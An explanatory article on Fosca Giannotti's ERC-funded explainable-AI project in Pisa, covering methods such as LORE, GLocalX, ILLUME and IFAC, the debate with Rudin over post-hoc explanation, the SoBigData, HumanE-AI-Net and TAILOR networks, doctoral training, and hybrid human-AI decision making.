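# Fosca Giannotti's ERC project on explainable AI and its role in European human-centered AI networks

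## The ERC project and the SoBigData research infrastructure

Explainable AI is the field of computer science that tries to make the decisions of machine-learning models understandable to people. Many of these models are black boxes, either because their owners keep the inner workings secret or because the workings are too complex for users to follow. From 2019 to 2025, the European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the European Union, supported a project on this problem in Pisa. The computer scientist Fosca Giannotti led the project, titled "Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making" (XAI).

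Giannotti belongs to the Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining Laboratory (KDD Lab), a joint group of the University of Pisa, the Scuola Normale Superiore and ISTI, an institute of Italy's National Research Council (CNR). Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa has co-written much of the work with her. The lab's research on explanation grew out of an earlier interest in the harms of data mining. In 2008 Pedreschi and two colleagues published a paper on detecting discrimination in records of past decisions. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, credit it with starting a rich literature, and they saw that some of its ideas could also help explain opaque algorithms. By 2023 the lab was working on explainability, fairness and privacy together, and Giannotti, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy AI at KDD Lab*, listed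 eleven projects in which the ethics of AI was a central topic.

The EU funded those projects in different ways. The XAI project has an ERC grant, which goes to one researcher who chooses the question and leads the team. SoBigData is a research infrastructure, a lasting shared facility of data, software and computing that a consortium runs for outside researchers. HumanE-AI-Net and TAILOR, in which the lab also took part, are networks of excellence, which are consortia that link existing laboratories through joint projects, events and training.

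### The grant

Giannotti applied in 2018 for an ERC Advanced Grant, which funds established researchers. KDD Lab's *ERC Advanced Grant to Fosca Giannotti* puts the award at 2.5 million euros over five years. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, reproduces her proposal in *Justifying AI decision making*. The proposal opens with a wealthy friend who asked his bank for a credit card and got a very low limit. Neither the teller nor the bank's executives could explain why. After a long investigation, the friend learned that an algorithm had lowered his score because the former owner of his house had bad credit.

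Giannotti proposed a "local-to-global" framework for such cases. The team would first explain single decisions in the form of logic rules, and then generalise from many of those explanations to a simple account of the whole model. The final report, CORDIS's *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*, divides the work into five research activities:

- algorithms for local and global explanation, and algorithms that are transparent by design
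- languages for expressing explanations as logic rules with a statistical and causal meaning
- a "watchdog" platform for sharing datasets and explanation algorithms
- case studies, some of them with end users
- the relation of explanation to ethics and law

The project ran a year longer than planned. KDD Lab's *Science and technology for the eXplanation of AI decision making* gives 30 September 2024 as the end date, but the last reporting period closed on 30 September 2025. The host institution probably changed from CNR to the Scuola Normale during the project. The lab's page places Giannotti at CNR, but by 2023 she gave the Scuola Normale as her address. CORDIS now lists the host under the Scuola Normale's Pisa postcode, 56126, whereas CNR's Pisa institute is at 56124. Other institutions in Pisa share 56126, so the postcode alone does not prove the transfer.

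The project team reports about 150 publications, 72 of them open access, as well as 14 doctoral theses on explainable AI, 26 workshops and more than 42 keynote talks. The publication total overstates the amount of work on explanation, because the CORDIS list of the grant's publications includes papers on traffic routes and urban emissions and on the Dutch inter-industry production network, which are at most loosely related to the subject.

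### LORE, GLocalX and ILLUME

The final report names LORE (Local Rule-Based Explanations) as the core of the project. Guidotti and colleagues released it in May 2018, sixteen months before the grant began, so the ERC funded the method's extension rather than its invention. LORE produces post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate procedure explains a model that has already been trained. It doesn't need access to the model's code, but it must be able to query the model as often as necessary. The idea is that the boundary between "yes" and "no" can be simple near any one case even if it is very tangled overall.

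In an invented example, a bank's model rejects a loan application from someone who earns 1,800 euros a month, wants to borrow 12,000 euros and already owes 6,000.

LORE begins by generating artificial applicants who resemble this one. It starts from identical copies and, over ten rounds, swaps values between them, replaces some values at random and favours the best-scoring results. It does this twice, once to collect similar applicants whom the model refuses and once to collect similar applicants whom it accepts. The black box labels every artificial applicant along the way, because the score depends on its answer. For the refused group, the score of an artificial applicant *z*, given the original applicant *x* and the model *b*, is

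score(*z*) = I(*b*(*z*) = *b*(*x*)) + (1 − *d*(*x*, *z*)) − I(*z* = *x*)

Here I(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and *d* is a distance between 0 and 1. A refused applicant at distance 0.05 scores 1 + 0.95 = 1.95. An accepted applicant at the same distance scores 0.95, and an exact copy of the original scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The search therefore moves towards close neighbours with the wanted decision. For the accepted group, the first term becomes I(*b*(*z*) ≠ *b*(*x*)).

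LORE then fits a small decision tree to the labelled neighbours. Guidotti and colleagues used 1,000 neighbours per case. Suppose that, in the resulting tree, applicants who earn 2,100 euros or less get a loan only if they ask for 8,000 or less, and applicants who earn more get one only if they owe 5,000 or less. The explanation is our applicant's path through the tree, in which an income of at most 2,100 and a request above 8,000 lead to refusal.

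The same tree yields a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have to change in a case for the decision to change. For each path that ends in a loan, LORE counts the conditions that the applicant fails to meet. He fails one on the path for lower earners (the size of the request) and two on the path for higher earners (income and debt). LORE selects the path with the fewest failures, so the explanation is that a request for 8,000 euros would have succeeded.

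The changed application would have succeeded with the tree, but the bank's model might still have rejected it. Guidotti and colleagues measured how often the two agree by testing LORE on data about incomes, criminal defendants and credit applicants, with three types of black box. On the cases they wanted to explain, the tree gave the same answer as the black box 96% of the time. When they made the changes that each counterfactual recommended and submitted the new case to the black box, the two agreed only 58.8% of the time. In about four cases out of ten, then, a person who followed LORE's advice exactly would have got the same decision again. Simpler ways of generating neighbours did worse, with agreement between 34.9% and 50.1%. The lab published a revised version of LORE in 2022 that aimed at more stable and actionable explanations.

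A LORE rule covers one neighbourhood. *GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) supplied the other half of the local-to-global plan with an algorithm that merges many local rules into a compact set that imitates the whole model. The algorithm takes into account the data each rule covers and the logical relations between rules. The abstract reports that small, simple models of this kind can emulate several black boxes accurately, and that accuracy and comprehensibility often go together.

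LORE builds a new neighbourhood and a new tree for every case. *Explanations Go Linear* (Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) describes local explainers in general as unstable, sensitive to their settings, slow and sometimes misleading, and attributes these faults mainly to how they generate neighbours. Its alternative, ILLUME, uses no neighbourhoods and trains once for the whole dataset.

A neural network learns to produce a separate table of weights *W*(*x*) for each case *x*. Multiplying the case by its table gives new features, *z* = *W*(*x*)*x*. A single simple model, such as a logistic regression with coefficients *β*, then learns to imitate the black box from these features. Because the multiplication is linear for each case, ILLUME can carry the coefficients back to the original inputs. The importance of input *j* is the sum of *β*ᵣ × *W*ⱼᵣ(*x*) over all new features *r*. If income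 enters two new features with weights 0.5 and 0.2, and their coefficients are 2 and −1, its importance for this applicant is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 (again with invented numbers). The coefficients are the same for every applicant, but the table differs, so income may matter less for someone else. With a decision tree in place of the regression, ILLUME produces rules.

When the simple model and the black box disagree about a case, ILLUME uses the explanation for the nearest case on which they agree and which received the same decision. Piaggesi and colleagues call this "perfect fidelity", though it also means that some applicants receive a reason computed for somebody else.

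### The dispute over post-hoc explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejected the use of post-hoc explanations of black-box models for decisions with serious consequences. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such an explanation can never match its model completely, since one that did would make the model unnecessary. If an explainer agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the person who receives an explanation cannot know whether it is correct.

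Matching answers would not be enough either, because two models can reach the same answers from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.

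She recommends models that are interpretable by design, whose structure people can read as the explanation. She argues that such models usually lose little or no accuracy on data with meaningful columns. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

LORE avoids the error in the COMPAS story. It varies only the inputs that the black box takes, so its rules cannot mention race if the model never receives it. But LORE's decision tree learns only from the model's outputs, so it may not split on the inputs the model relied on.

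The lab has responded to the objection mostly by working on both post-hoc explanation and interpretable models. Giannotti and colleagues state this as their aim, and the ERC publication list includes interpretable models such as Geolet, which classifies trajectories. The best argument for keeping post-hoc methods was already in the LORE paper, which predates Rudin's. In a court case, or when a company stress-tests a component of its product, somebody has to examine a model that already exists. That is a good reason to have auditing tools, but a much weaker reason to build a new black box for lending. The GLocalX results weaken it further, because if a small set of rules often imitates the black box accurately, a bank could use the rules instead.

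Recent evidence on faithfulness supports Rudin more than it supports the explainers. *CFIRE* (2025), which presents a later method for combining local explanations into rules, starts from the problem that different explainers give different explanations for the same prediction. Users have no obvious way to choose between them. To test faithfulness, Piaggesi and colleagues built artificial classifiers for which they knew the correct explanations, then compared ILLUME with two widely used explainers, LIME and SHAP. The scores below are for rule-based classifiers, and higher is better.

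| Method | 4 relevant inputs | 16 relevant and 48 irrelevant inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ILLUME (with logistic regression) | 0.588 | 0.077 |
| LIME | 0.420 | 0.054 |
| SHAP | 0.303 | 0.030 |
| Plain logistic regression on the raw inputs | 0.275 | 0.080 |

ILLUME clearly outperforms the other methods on the small problem. On the large one, all the methods do badly, and a single plain regression does as well as ILLUME. Another difficulty for the lab's position is that Guidotti and colleagues designed LORE, and Piaggesi and colleagues designed ILLUME, for tables with named columns, the kind of data for which Rudin's case against black boxes is strongest.

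In its 2025 call, the ERC funded a successor to the project by giving ILLUME a Proof of Concept grant, a smaller award for bringing a research result closer to use. According to CORDIS, the team will apply ILLUME to pharmacology and cancer research with biomedical scientists, build an interface for it and extend it to images, time series and high-dimensional data such as genetic and protein measurements. The decline with more inputs matters for this work because genetic datasets commonly have thousands of columns, far more than the 64 in the harder test.

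### SoBigData

SoBigData began in 2015, before the XAI project, as an EU-funded research infrastructure for "social mining", the study of society through the digital traces people leave, such as phone records, GPS tracks and social media posts. Trasarti, Grossi and colleagues describe its main services in *SoBigData RI*. Researchers can search a catalogue of datasets and methods, run the methods on SoBigData's computers, take courses, or visit one of 17 European sites for two weeks to two months. CNR coordinates SoBigData, and Giannotti was its coordinator when she won her ERC grant. Three other members of the consortium won Advanced Grants in the same round.

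Successive grants have sustained SoBigData. SoBigData++ ran from January 2020 to December 2024, according to KDD Lab's *European Integrated Infrastructure for Social Mining and Big Data Analytics*. In 2021 SoBigData entered the roadmap of the European Strategy Forum on Research Infrastructures (ESFRI). ESFRI sets investment priorities for the next 10 to 20 years, according to the European Commission's *What are Research Infrastructures?* A preparatory phase began in October 2022. It received 3.2 million euros, according to OpenAIRE, a European database of research output. SoBigData.it strengthens the Italian part of the infrastructure with money from NextGenerationEU, the EU's pandemic recovery fund.

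SoBigData's clearest link with the XAI project is one of its research strands, "Social Impact of AI and explainable ML". Pappalardo, Pellungrini and Gionis (2021), in *Exploratory activities report and planning for the next period 1*, show how this strand turned research into shared resources. From January 2021, partners could propose "micro-projects", each of which had to deliver a blog post and something for the SoBigData platform, such as a method or a dataset. GLocalX and a method for explaining time series classifiers both went through this process and are in the catalogue. Setzu created the GLocalX entry and linked it to the code. Trasarti and colleagues also name the XAI project among the EU projects that SoBigData served.

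The XAI project also built its own shared facility, XAI-Lib, a software library of many explanation methods. It powers the watchdog platform, where researchers can compare algorithms using common quantitative measures. Giannotti had also promised to collect data on real decisions from the public through "crowdsensing", but the final report mentions no such collection. The report's summary places XAI-Lib on the code-hosting site GitHub and does not mention SoBigData.

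The ERC grant supported the development of explanation methods, the watchdog platform, the case studies and the legal and ethical work. SoBigData's grants supported the catalogue, the computing services, the visits and the training, but SoBigData++ also paid for research. Pappalardo and colleagues report LORE, GLocalX and a benchmarking survey of explanation methods as results of SoBigData++, and the ERC project also claims all three. However, Guidotti and colleagues had released LORE before either grant started.

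The acknowledgements in the lab's papers also show that the same people worked under several grants at once. Piaggesi and colleagues thank the ERC grant, SoBigData.it and two Italian programmes for supporting ILLUME. Giannotti and colleagues put the XAI project first in their 2023 list of projects, but they thank SoBigData++, SoBigData.it and another Italian programme for supporting the paper itself. Adding up the totals that each grant reports would therefore count a good deal of work twice.

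It is hard to establish how much outsiders use any of this. In March 2022 Trasarti and colleagues counted more than 9,000 registered users, more than 80 supported visits and more than 750 people trained since 2015. Registration is free and gives little indication of use, and the pandemic had stopped the visits for part of that time. No comparable figures are available for the explanation methods. The *GLocalX* page on D4Science, the platform that hosts the catalogue, shows no followers or ratings. This is weak evidence, since researchers can download the code from GitHub without leaving a trace on D4Science.

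SoBigData's legal status is still provisional, and its partners want it to become a European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC), a legal form the EU created for such facilities. In the first year of the preparatory phase, they settled on a legal status and planned the statutes, according to CORDIS's *SoBigData RI Preparatory Phase Project*. The current grant, SoBigData IP, comes from a 2025 call and has 25 participants besides the coordinator. It is worth 1.36 million euros, according to OpenAIRE's *SoBigData IP*, well under half the sum for the preparatory phase. CORDIS describes the move to an ERIC as "underway". The wait is not unusual. DANUBIUS-RI, an infrastructure for the study of rivers and seas, joined the ESFRI roadmap in 2016 and became an ERIC only in June 2025, according to the European Commission's *DANUBIUS-RI becomes a European Research Infrastructure Consortium* (2025).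 At that pace, SoBigData would become an ERIC in about 2030, and until then it must keep winning fixed-term grants.

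## HumanE-AI-Net, TAILOR and the training of researchers

HumanE-AI-Net and TAILOR both began in September 2020, about a year into the XAI project. The EU funded them under the same topic as two other AI networks, AI4Media and ELISE. A network of excellence gives each participant much less money than an ERC grant gives its team. HumanE-AI-Net received just under 12 million euros from the EU, according to CORDIS's *Początek nowej ery współpracy człowieka i sztucznej inteligencji*, and CORDIS's *Making artificial intelligence human-centric* lists 59 participants besides the coordinator. Each organisation therefore received about 200,000 euros on average over four years, while Giannotti's ERC grant gave one team 2.5 million.

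### HumanE-AI-Net

Paul Lukowicz of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) coordinated the network. In CORDIS's *Establishing a new era in human-AI collaboration*, he says the kind of AI the network's members wanted to build would be like a "cognitive exoskeleton", which strengthens what people can already do. The network therefore brought AI researchers together with specialists in human-computer interaction, social science and law. Giannotti managed the work at CNR, where five institutes took part, according to CNR's *HumanE-AI-Net*. Pedreschi led the University of Pisa's team.

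KDD Lab's *HumanE AI Network* gives 31 August 2023 as the network's end date, whereas CORDIS and *HumanE-AI-Net*, from the project partner BSC, give 31 August 2024. The later date is almost certainly right, because CORDIS is the EU's own record and the German partner fortiss announced the end of the project "after four years" in *Shaping the digital future with "AI Made in Europe"*. The earlier date is probably the original deadline, which some websites kept after an extension.

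Most of the research was done in micro-projects, in which two or more partners worked together for one to four months and had to produce something others could use, such as a paper, a dataset, a demonstration or a tutorial. One team built a system that shows surgeons the position of a pancreatic tumour through augmented-reality glasses, and another worked on chatbots to help migrants deal with official forms. The network reported to CORDIS that it started nearly 70 micro-projects and counted 82 publications in its first 18 months. It encouraged partners to bring in work from outside the network, which made micro-projects easy to start, but some of the 82 publications would probably have appeared anyway.

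CNR and the University of Pisa ran one micro-project with the Portuguese institute INESC TEC on sequences of events in social media, such as the spread of a piece of information. According to AI4Europe, the EU's online catalogue of AI resources, the partners studied models that infer hidden variables behind the events to predict and explain what comes next.

The network also used AI4Europe to share existing tools, including LORE, which the network did not develop. AI4Europe's *LORE* page made the method easier to find, but the page dates from June 2021 and so predates the lab's revised version of the method. The page is categorized under "Earth Observation", although LORE explains decisions about rows in a table.

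### IFAC, a micro-project on unfair decisions

Another Pisa micro-project did produce a new method, software called IFAC (Interpretable and Fair Abstaining Classifier). The partners were Pedreschi, Roberto Pellungrini of the Scuola Normale and Daphne Lenders of the University of Antwerp, according to AI4Europe's *A tool for mitigating algorithmic biases through explanations*. IFAC works on top of an ordinary classifier, which may be a black box, and selects predictions that a person should review, either because the classifier is unsure or because the prediction looks discriminatory. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

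IFAC first looks for groups that the classifier may treat unfairly. It uses a measure called selective lift, which Pedreschi and colleagues had introduced in their earlier research on discrimination:

slift = conf(*L*, *S* → *Y*) − conf(*L*, not *S* → *Y*)

*L* stands for features that may legitimately affect the decision, *S* for sensitive ones such as race or sex, and *Y* for the outcome. The confidence, conf, is the share of people with the given features who get that outcome. In the paper's example, 90% of black people with a master's degree have the outcome "low income", compared with 40% of other people with a master's degree, so the selective lift is 0.50. IFAC keeps such a rule if the difference is statistically significant and the outcome is the less common one in the comparison group, as "low income" is here.

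A group-level pattern doesn't prove that a particular prediction is unfair, so IFAC then compares the individual with similar people. In the income experiment, it found the ten white men in the training data most similar to that person and the ten most similar people who were not white men. If eight of the white men had high incomes but only four of the others did (these numbers are invented), the gap would be 0.4. Lenders and colleagues set the limit at 0.3, so IFAC would mark the prediction as unfair.

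What happens next depends on how confident the classifier is:

| | Classifier is confident | Classifier is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction passes the fairness checks | IFAC keeps it | A person reviews it |
| Prediction fails the fairness checks | A person reviews it | IFAC reverses it |

IFAC reverses the predictions in the last cell without human review, which is awkward for a tool meant to strengthen human oversight. Lenders and colleagues reason that a prediction that is both unfair and uncertain is probably wrong. Users can limit these reversals by reserving more of the review quota for unfair predictions, and the researchers reserved as much as possible in the main experiments.

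They tested IFAC on income data and on criminal cases from Wisconsin, with a review quota of about 20% of cases, and compared it with a standard method that refers only uncertain predictions. On the income data, IFAC was three percentage points less accurate on the remaining cases with each of the three classifiers they tried (80% against 83% with a random forest), but it treated groups more equally. With the standard method and a random forest, the rate at which the classifier mistook high earners for low earners differed by 0.4 between white men and black women. This gap was wider than with no referrals, because the standard method reduced these errors only for white men. With IFAC, the largest gap between any two groups was 0.2. On the Wisconsin data, the two methods were about equally accurate, and the gain in fairness was smaller.

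The explanations are meant to help the reviewer judge each case. The classifier predicted low incomes for two black women in their thirties who worked in management, and IFAC referred both cases under the same group rule. Many of the white men it compared with the first woman had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might reasonably keep the prediction. The men compared with the second woman matched her in education and hours, which gives a reviewer good grounds to overrule the classifier.

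This approach avoids part of Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanation. The rules and comparisons are the actual reasons for the referral, so they cannot misrepresent it. But they do not show how the underlying classifier reached its prediction, and IFAC gives no explanation to people whose predictions it keeps.

Lenders and colleagues measured accuracy and fairness only on the cases the machine decided. They did not test whether people make better decisions on the referred cases, which is important for a tool of this kind, and left user studies to future research. AI4Europe mentions a study in which potential users thought aloud while trying out ways to reduce bias, but gives no results.

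It is also unclear how much the network contributed. AI4Europe lists IFAC's code as the outcome of the micro-project, yet Lenders and colleagues do not mention HumanE-AI-Net in their acknowledgements. The Pisa authors acknowledge the ERC grant, SoBigData.it, the Italian partnership FAIR and TANGO, a later EU project on hybrid decision making, while Lenders and her Antwerp colleague had Belgian funding. The omission may be an oversight, or the network may have brought Antwerp and Pisa together while other grants paid for most of the research.

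### The conference on hybrid human-AI systems

HumanE-AI-Net's most durable result is probably the annual conference on Hybrid Human-Artificial Intelligence (HHAI), which it started in 2022 with the Dutch Hybrid Intelligence Centre. Lukowicz thinks venues define scientific communities, and he expected the series to outlive the project.

Pisa hosted the fourth conference from 9 to 13 June 2025. Pedreschi was one of the organisers, and Luca Pappalardo of CNR was one of the four programme committee chairs, according to EasyChair's *HHAI 2025*. The organisers advertised four keynotes, 14 workshops and six tutorials in a notice to the AoIR mailing list. Two of the three editors of the *Proceedings of HHAI 2025 Workshops* also worked in Pisa, one at the Scuola Normale and one at CNR.

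The fifth conference took place in Brussels in July 2026, almost two years after the network's funding ended. Two Brussels universities and FARI, an AI institute in the city, organised it and charged 750 euros for entry, according to FARI's *HHAI2026*. The community has therefore outlasted the grant, partly thanks to the Dutch centre. Its make-up is closer to that of an ordinary AI conference than the founders may have hoped. *Characterising HHAI as a Research Field* (2026), a review of the conference's literature, found a range of disciplines, topics and methods, but computer science predominated.

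The EU has since turned to other networks, including dAIEDGE, which DFKI also coordinated. It ran from September 2023 to August 2026 with 10.7 million euros, according to CORDIS's *A network of excellence for distributed, trustworthy, efficient and scalable AI*. It focused on AI that runs on local devices rather than in data centres, so it did not continue HumanE-AI-Net's work on collaboration between people and machines.

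### TAILOR and its handbook

Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University in Sweden coordinated TAILOR, which had 54 partners in 20 European countries. About 100 other laboratories joined the network without becoming grant partners. TAILOR's scientific aim was to make AI more trustworthy by combining learning, reasoning and optimisation, which researchers often develop separately. Learning finds patterns in data, reasoning derives conclusions from stated facts and rules, and optimisation looks for the best choice within given limits. A bank, for example, could learn from past loans who is likely to repay, use reasoning to apply the legal rules on lending, and use optimisation to divide a fixed budget among applicants. The combination is attractive mainly because people can check explicit rules and limits more easily than patterns inside a learned model.

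TAILOR published a research roadmap for 2022 to 2030 and the *Handbook of Trustworthy AI*, an online encyclopedia for students, researchers and other non-specialists. Umberto Straccia and Francesca Pratesi of CNR in Pisa coordinated the handbook. It has chapters on explainable AI, safety, fairness, accountability, privacy and sustainability, according to KInIT's *TAILOR Handbook*. Pratesi explains in CORDIS's *Paving the way for AI we can trust* that the handbook was needed because the field lacked common terms and definitions.

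TAILOR's entry on the lab's own subject, *Explainable AI*, gives an idea of the level. It introduces the topic with a classifier that researchers trained on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, deliberately chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. An explanation that highlights the snow reveals the mistake immediately.

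The entry then divides the field into four problems: explaining a whole model, explaining one of its decisions, examining how its behaviour changes with its input, and building a transparent model from the start. GLocalX addresses the first problem and LORE, which has its own entry, addresses the second. The entry adds that good explanations are hard to write because a detailed one may describe the system accurately but be useless to most readers, while a short one is easier to follow but leaves things out.

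It is a clear introduction, but it has gaps. It traces explainable AI to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, although researchers were already building explanations into expert systems in the 1970s. It treats post-hoc explanation and transparent models as two branches of the same field, and none of its eight references is to Rudin, so a student would not learn from it that the choice between them is controversial.

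Pratesi adapted the entry from a chapter that she wrote with Roberto Trasarti and Giannotti, and from a 2018 survey of explanation methods by Guidotti, Giannotti, Pedreschi and three colleagues. Giannotti therefore contributed to the entry as a co-author of its sources, and the survey predates the XAI project. Pratesi mentions the project in a passage about the facility for sharing datasets and explanation algorithms that it was developing with SoBigData++. She promises links to the software once it is ready, but the entry does not contain them.

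### How much the networks joined up research

TAILOR's early figures show little cooperation between its partners. It produced more than 100 scientific articles in its first 18 months, but reported that just over 14 involved two or more partners, according to CORDIS. The pandemic partly explains this, since the partners could not hold project meetings in person during that period, and joint papers take time. TAILOR also had a fund for joint projects and long research visits, and expected more interest in it once people could travel.

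HumanE-AI-Net required every micro-project to have at least two partners, which was probably a better way to encourage cooperation. But its 82 publications are not directly comparable with TAILOR's 14, because a joint project can still lead to papers by one partner alone. The two networks also worked together, helping to organise three workshops where researchers and industry discussed AI in the public sector, transport and healthcare.

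All these figures come from the networks' own reports. The partners' closing statements are even less informative. Fortiss, for example, credits HumanE-AI-Net with better diagnosis in healthcare and more efficient manufacturing, but gives no measurements of either. The two 18-month reports don't show that the networks changed how laboratories work, because they neither compare members with similar laboratories outside the networks nor count the collaborations that continued without the funding.

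### Training

The four networks and VISION, a consortium that worked alongside them, jointly founded the International AI Doctoral Academy, which gives doctoral students access to courses and experts across Europe. HumanE-AI-Net also organised the 2021 edition of the Advanced Course on AI, which the European association EurAI sponsors every other year. Sixty students in Berlin and 50 online attended the four-day course on human-centered AI, which had 14 tutorials and four keynotes. The network supplied more than half of the lectures. About 250 people followed the closing public session, where the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Yoshua Bengio spoke.

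Italy's national PhD in AI, which started in 2021, is a more lasting commitment than a four-day course. It consists of five linked programmes, and more than 60 universities and research institutions take part. Each programme has a lead university and a field of application, as University of Pisa's *National PhD in Artificial Intelligence* sets out:

| Field | Lead university |
|---|---|
| Health and life sciences | Campus Bio-Medico, Rome |
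| Agrifood and environment | Naples Federico II |
| Security and cybersecurity | Sapienza, Rome |
| Industry 4.0 | Politecnico di Torino |
| Society | Pisa |

Students in the Pisa programme, "AI for Society", enrol at the University of Pisa but usually work at whichever institution pays for their grant. They must pass at least three courses, totalling at least 80 hours of lectures, which they can choose from all five programmes. They also do 60 hours of other training, including two doctoral schools. Each thesis has at least two supervisors because the subjects cross disciplines. Students each have about 11,000 euros for research costs over the three years, and their grants rise by half while they are abroad.

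The KDD Lab has been central to this programme from the start. Pedreschi was an early coordinator, with Anna Monreale as his deputy. According to the University of Pisa, Salvatore Ruggieri is now coordinator and Monreale is still deputy. Ruggieri and Monreale co-wrote the 2018 survey with Giannotti and Pedreschi. Giannotti, Pedreschi, Guidotti and Pappalardo sit on the programme's board, but the lab is a small minority of its more than 90 members, who come from all over Italy.

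The University of Pisa lists explainable AI first among the topics the programme will focus on. One scholarship topic in the university's *Tema Borse Dottorato* (2023) was far from the lab's usual subjects. It combined explainable AI with extended reality to classify archaeological finds and reconstruct ancient buildings, and its contact was at a CNR institute other than Giannotti's. The programme has probably done more than the networks to give explainable AI a permanent place in Italian research, because it admits students every year and has many sources of funding.

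The lab's most recent large source of research money in Italy is FAIR (Future Artificial Intelligence Research), a national partnership supported by the EU's pandemic recovery fund. Its strand on human-centered AI, led from Pisa, helped pay for the Pisa authors' work on IFAC. Giannotti joined Pedreschi and others in a round table of the strand's work-package leaders at WUCAI, a workshop on human-centered AI. Her talk there, according to WUCAI's *Fosca Giannotti*, was on "Explainable AI for synergistic human-AI collaboration".

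## The case for hybrid human-AI decision making

IFAC, which divides decisions between a classifier and a human reviewer, is an example of hybrid decision making, in which a person and an AI system both contribute to a decision under set rules. Giannotti and Pedreschi's argument for such arrangements is roughly that people should remain the ones who decide, that they can use a machine's advice well only if they know when to trust it, and that explanations help them judge this.

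The claim that people should keep control of decisions is a moral one. *Towards synergistic Human-AI collaboration in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, a 2023 conference paper by Punzi, Setzu and colleagues, including Giannotti and Pedreschi, calls for "humans retaining complete control and agency" and treats machines as auxiliary tools. The XAI project's final report on CORDIS states that AI can support decisions effectively only if users place "calibrated trust" in it, based on what the system can and cannot do. Too little or too much trust leads people to ignore good advice or repeat the system's mistakes, respectively.

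Explanations are supposed to produce this calibrated trust. In *The social dimensions of human-centered AI*, a talk in Buenos Aires, Giannotti (2023) called explainable AI a "basic building brick for preserving and expanding human autonomy". Her list of goals, borrowed from the American defence research agency DARPA, includes "I know when to trust you". But she also listed this kind of full user control among the open research questions.

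Giannotti usually starts with one person facing one recommendation. She told the Fondazione Giannino Bassetti that AI should increase people's capacity to decide "ma senza sostituirlo" (without replacing them), and that users should be able to contest its advice. Pedreschi focuses more on what happens when millions of people follow algorithms. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023), which he co-wrote, describes recommendation systems as "shaping our decisions and interactions instantly and profoundly". They differ only in emphasis, since Pedreschi also co-wrote the group's clinical studies and Giannotti spent much of her talk on social effects.

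### Oversight, deferral and learning together

*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini, Setzu, Giannotti and Pedreschi, 2024) sorts hybrid systems by how closely the person and the machine work together. Its running example is a dermatologist who uses a model to detect melanoma, a skin cancer.

Human oversight is the simplest arrangement: the model makes a prediction and the dermatologist accepts or rejects it. It has well-known weaknesses. Some overseers reject good advice because they have seen the machine make a mistake, while others approve whatever it produces. People are also much slower than machines, so they cannot check everything. Punzi and colleagues recommend explanations mainly as a remedy for these weaknesses, because seeing which features or rules a model used gives an overseer more information than the prediction alone.

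In learning to abstain, an algorithm chooses whether the model or the dermatologist decides each case. In one version, learning to reject, the model declines cases that look unlike its training data or fall close to the boundary between two answers. Another version, learning to defer, also uses the dermatologist's past decisions to estimate on which cases she is likely to do better than the model.

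In learning together, the dermatologist and the model exchange information repeatedly. The model shows its reasoning as well as its answer, and she can correct either, for instance by telling it to ignore a ruler that appears in many photographs of tumours. This approach is the group's ideal but also the least developed. Punzi and colleagues selected 15 papers on it for their survey, compared with 100 on abstaining. In the conference paper, they accept that nobody has shown people and machines can reach a shared understanding with current or foreseeable technology.

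Punzi and colleagues say that human control increases from oversight to abstaining to learning together, but it is doubtful that abstaining gives people more control than oversight. As they point out in the conference paper, the expert is expected to accept blindly every prediction the machine does not defer. A dermatologist who oversees a model can overrule it on any image, but one who works with a deferring model may never see most of the images.

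The attraction of deferral is that it uses human attention where it does the most good. The rule is to defer a case *x* when

*m*(*x*) > *h*(*x*) + *c*

Here *m*(*x*) is the probability that the model is wrong about the case, *h*(*x*) is the probability that the person is wrong, and *c* is the cost of consulting the person, measured in errors. In an invented example, the dermatologist errs in 10% of cases and consulting her costs as much as 0.05 errors. The system should then defer whenever its own expected error exceeds 15%. For 100 images of varying difficulty, the calculation looks like this:

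| Images | Model's error rate | Cost if the model decides | Cost if the dermatologist decides | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 4% | 2.8 | 10.5 | Model |
| 20 | 12% | 2.4 | 3.0 | Model |
| 10 | 30% | 3.0 | 1.5 | Dermatologist |

The total cost is 6.7, compared with 8.2 for the model alone and 15 for the dermatologist alone. The model handles the middle group, even though the dermatologist is slightly more accurate on it, because the extra accuracy is worth less than her time.

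The result depends on her being as accurate on the ten hard images as on the rest. If she errs on 30% of them too, sending them to her gives a total loss of 3.5, more than letting the model decide. Punzi and colleagues note this problem with learning to reject, since cases that are hard for a machine may also be hard for people. Learning to defer can avoid it by estimating the person's error separately for each case, which would raise the threshold for these images to 35%. But it needs records of her earlier decisions and the correct answers, which hospitals may not have.

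### DoctorXAI and the clinical studies

The group has tested its ideas about trust mainly in medicine. DoctorXAI, which Cecilia Panigutti, Alan Perotti and Pedreschi published in 2020, explains models that predict a patient's future diagnoses from records of past hospital visits. Like LORE, it derives each explanation from a decision tree. It also uses a standard classification of diseases, which groups related conditions, so that the explanation takes account of what the diagnoses mean.

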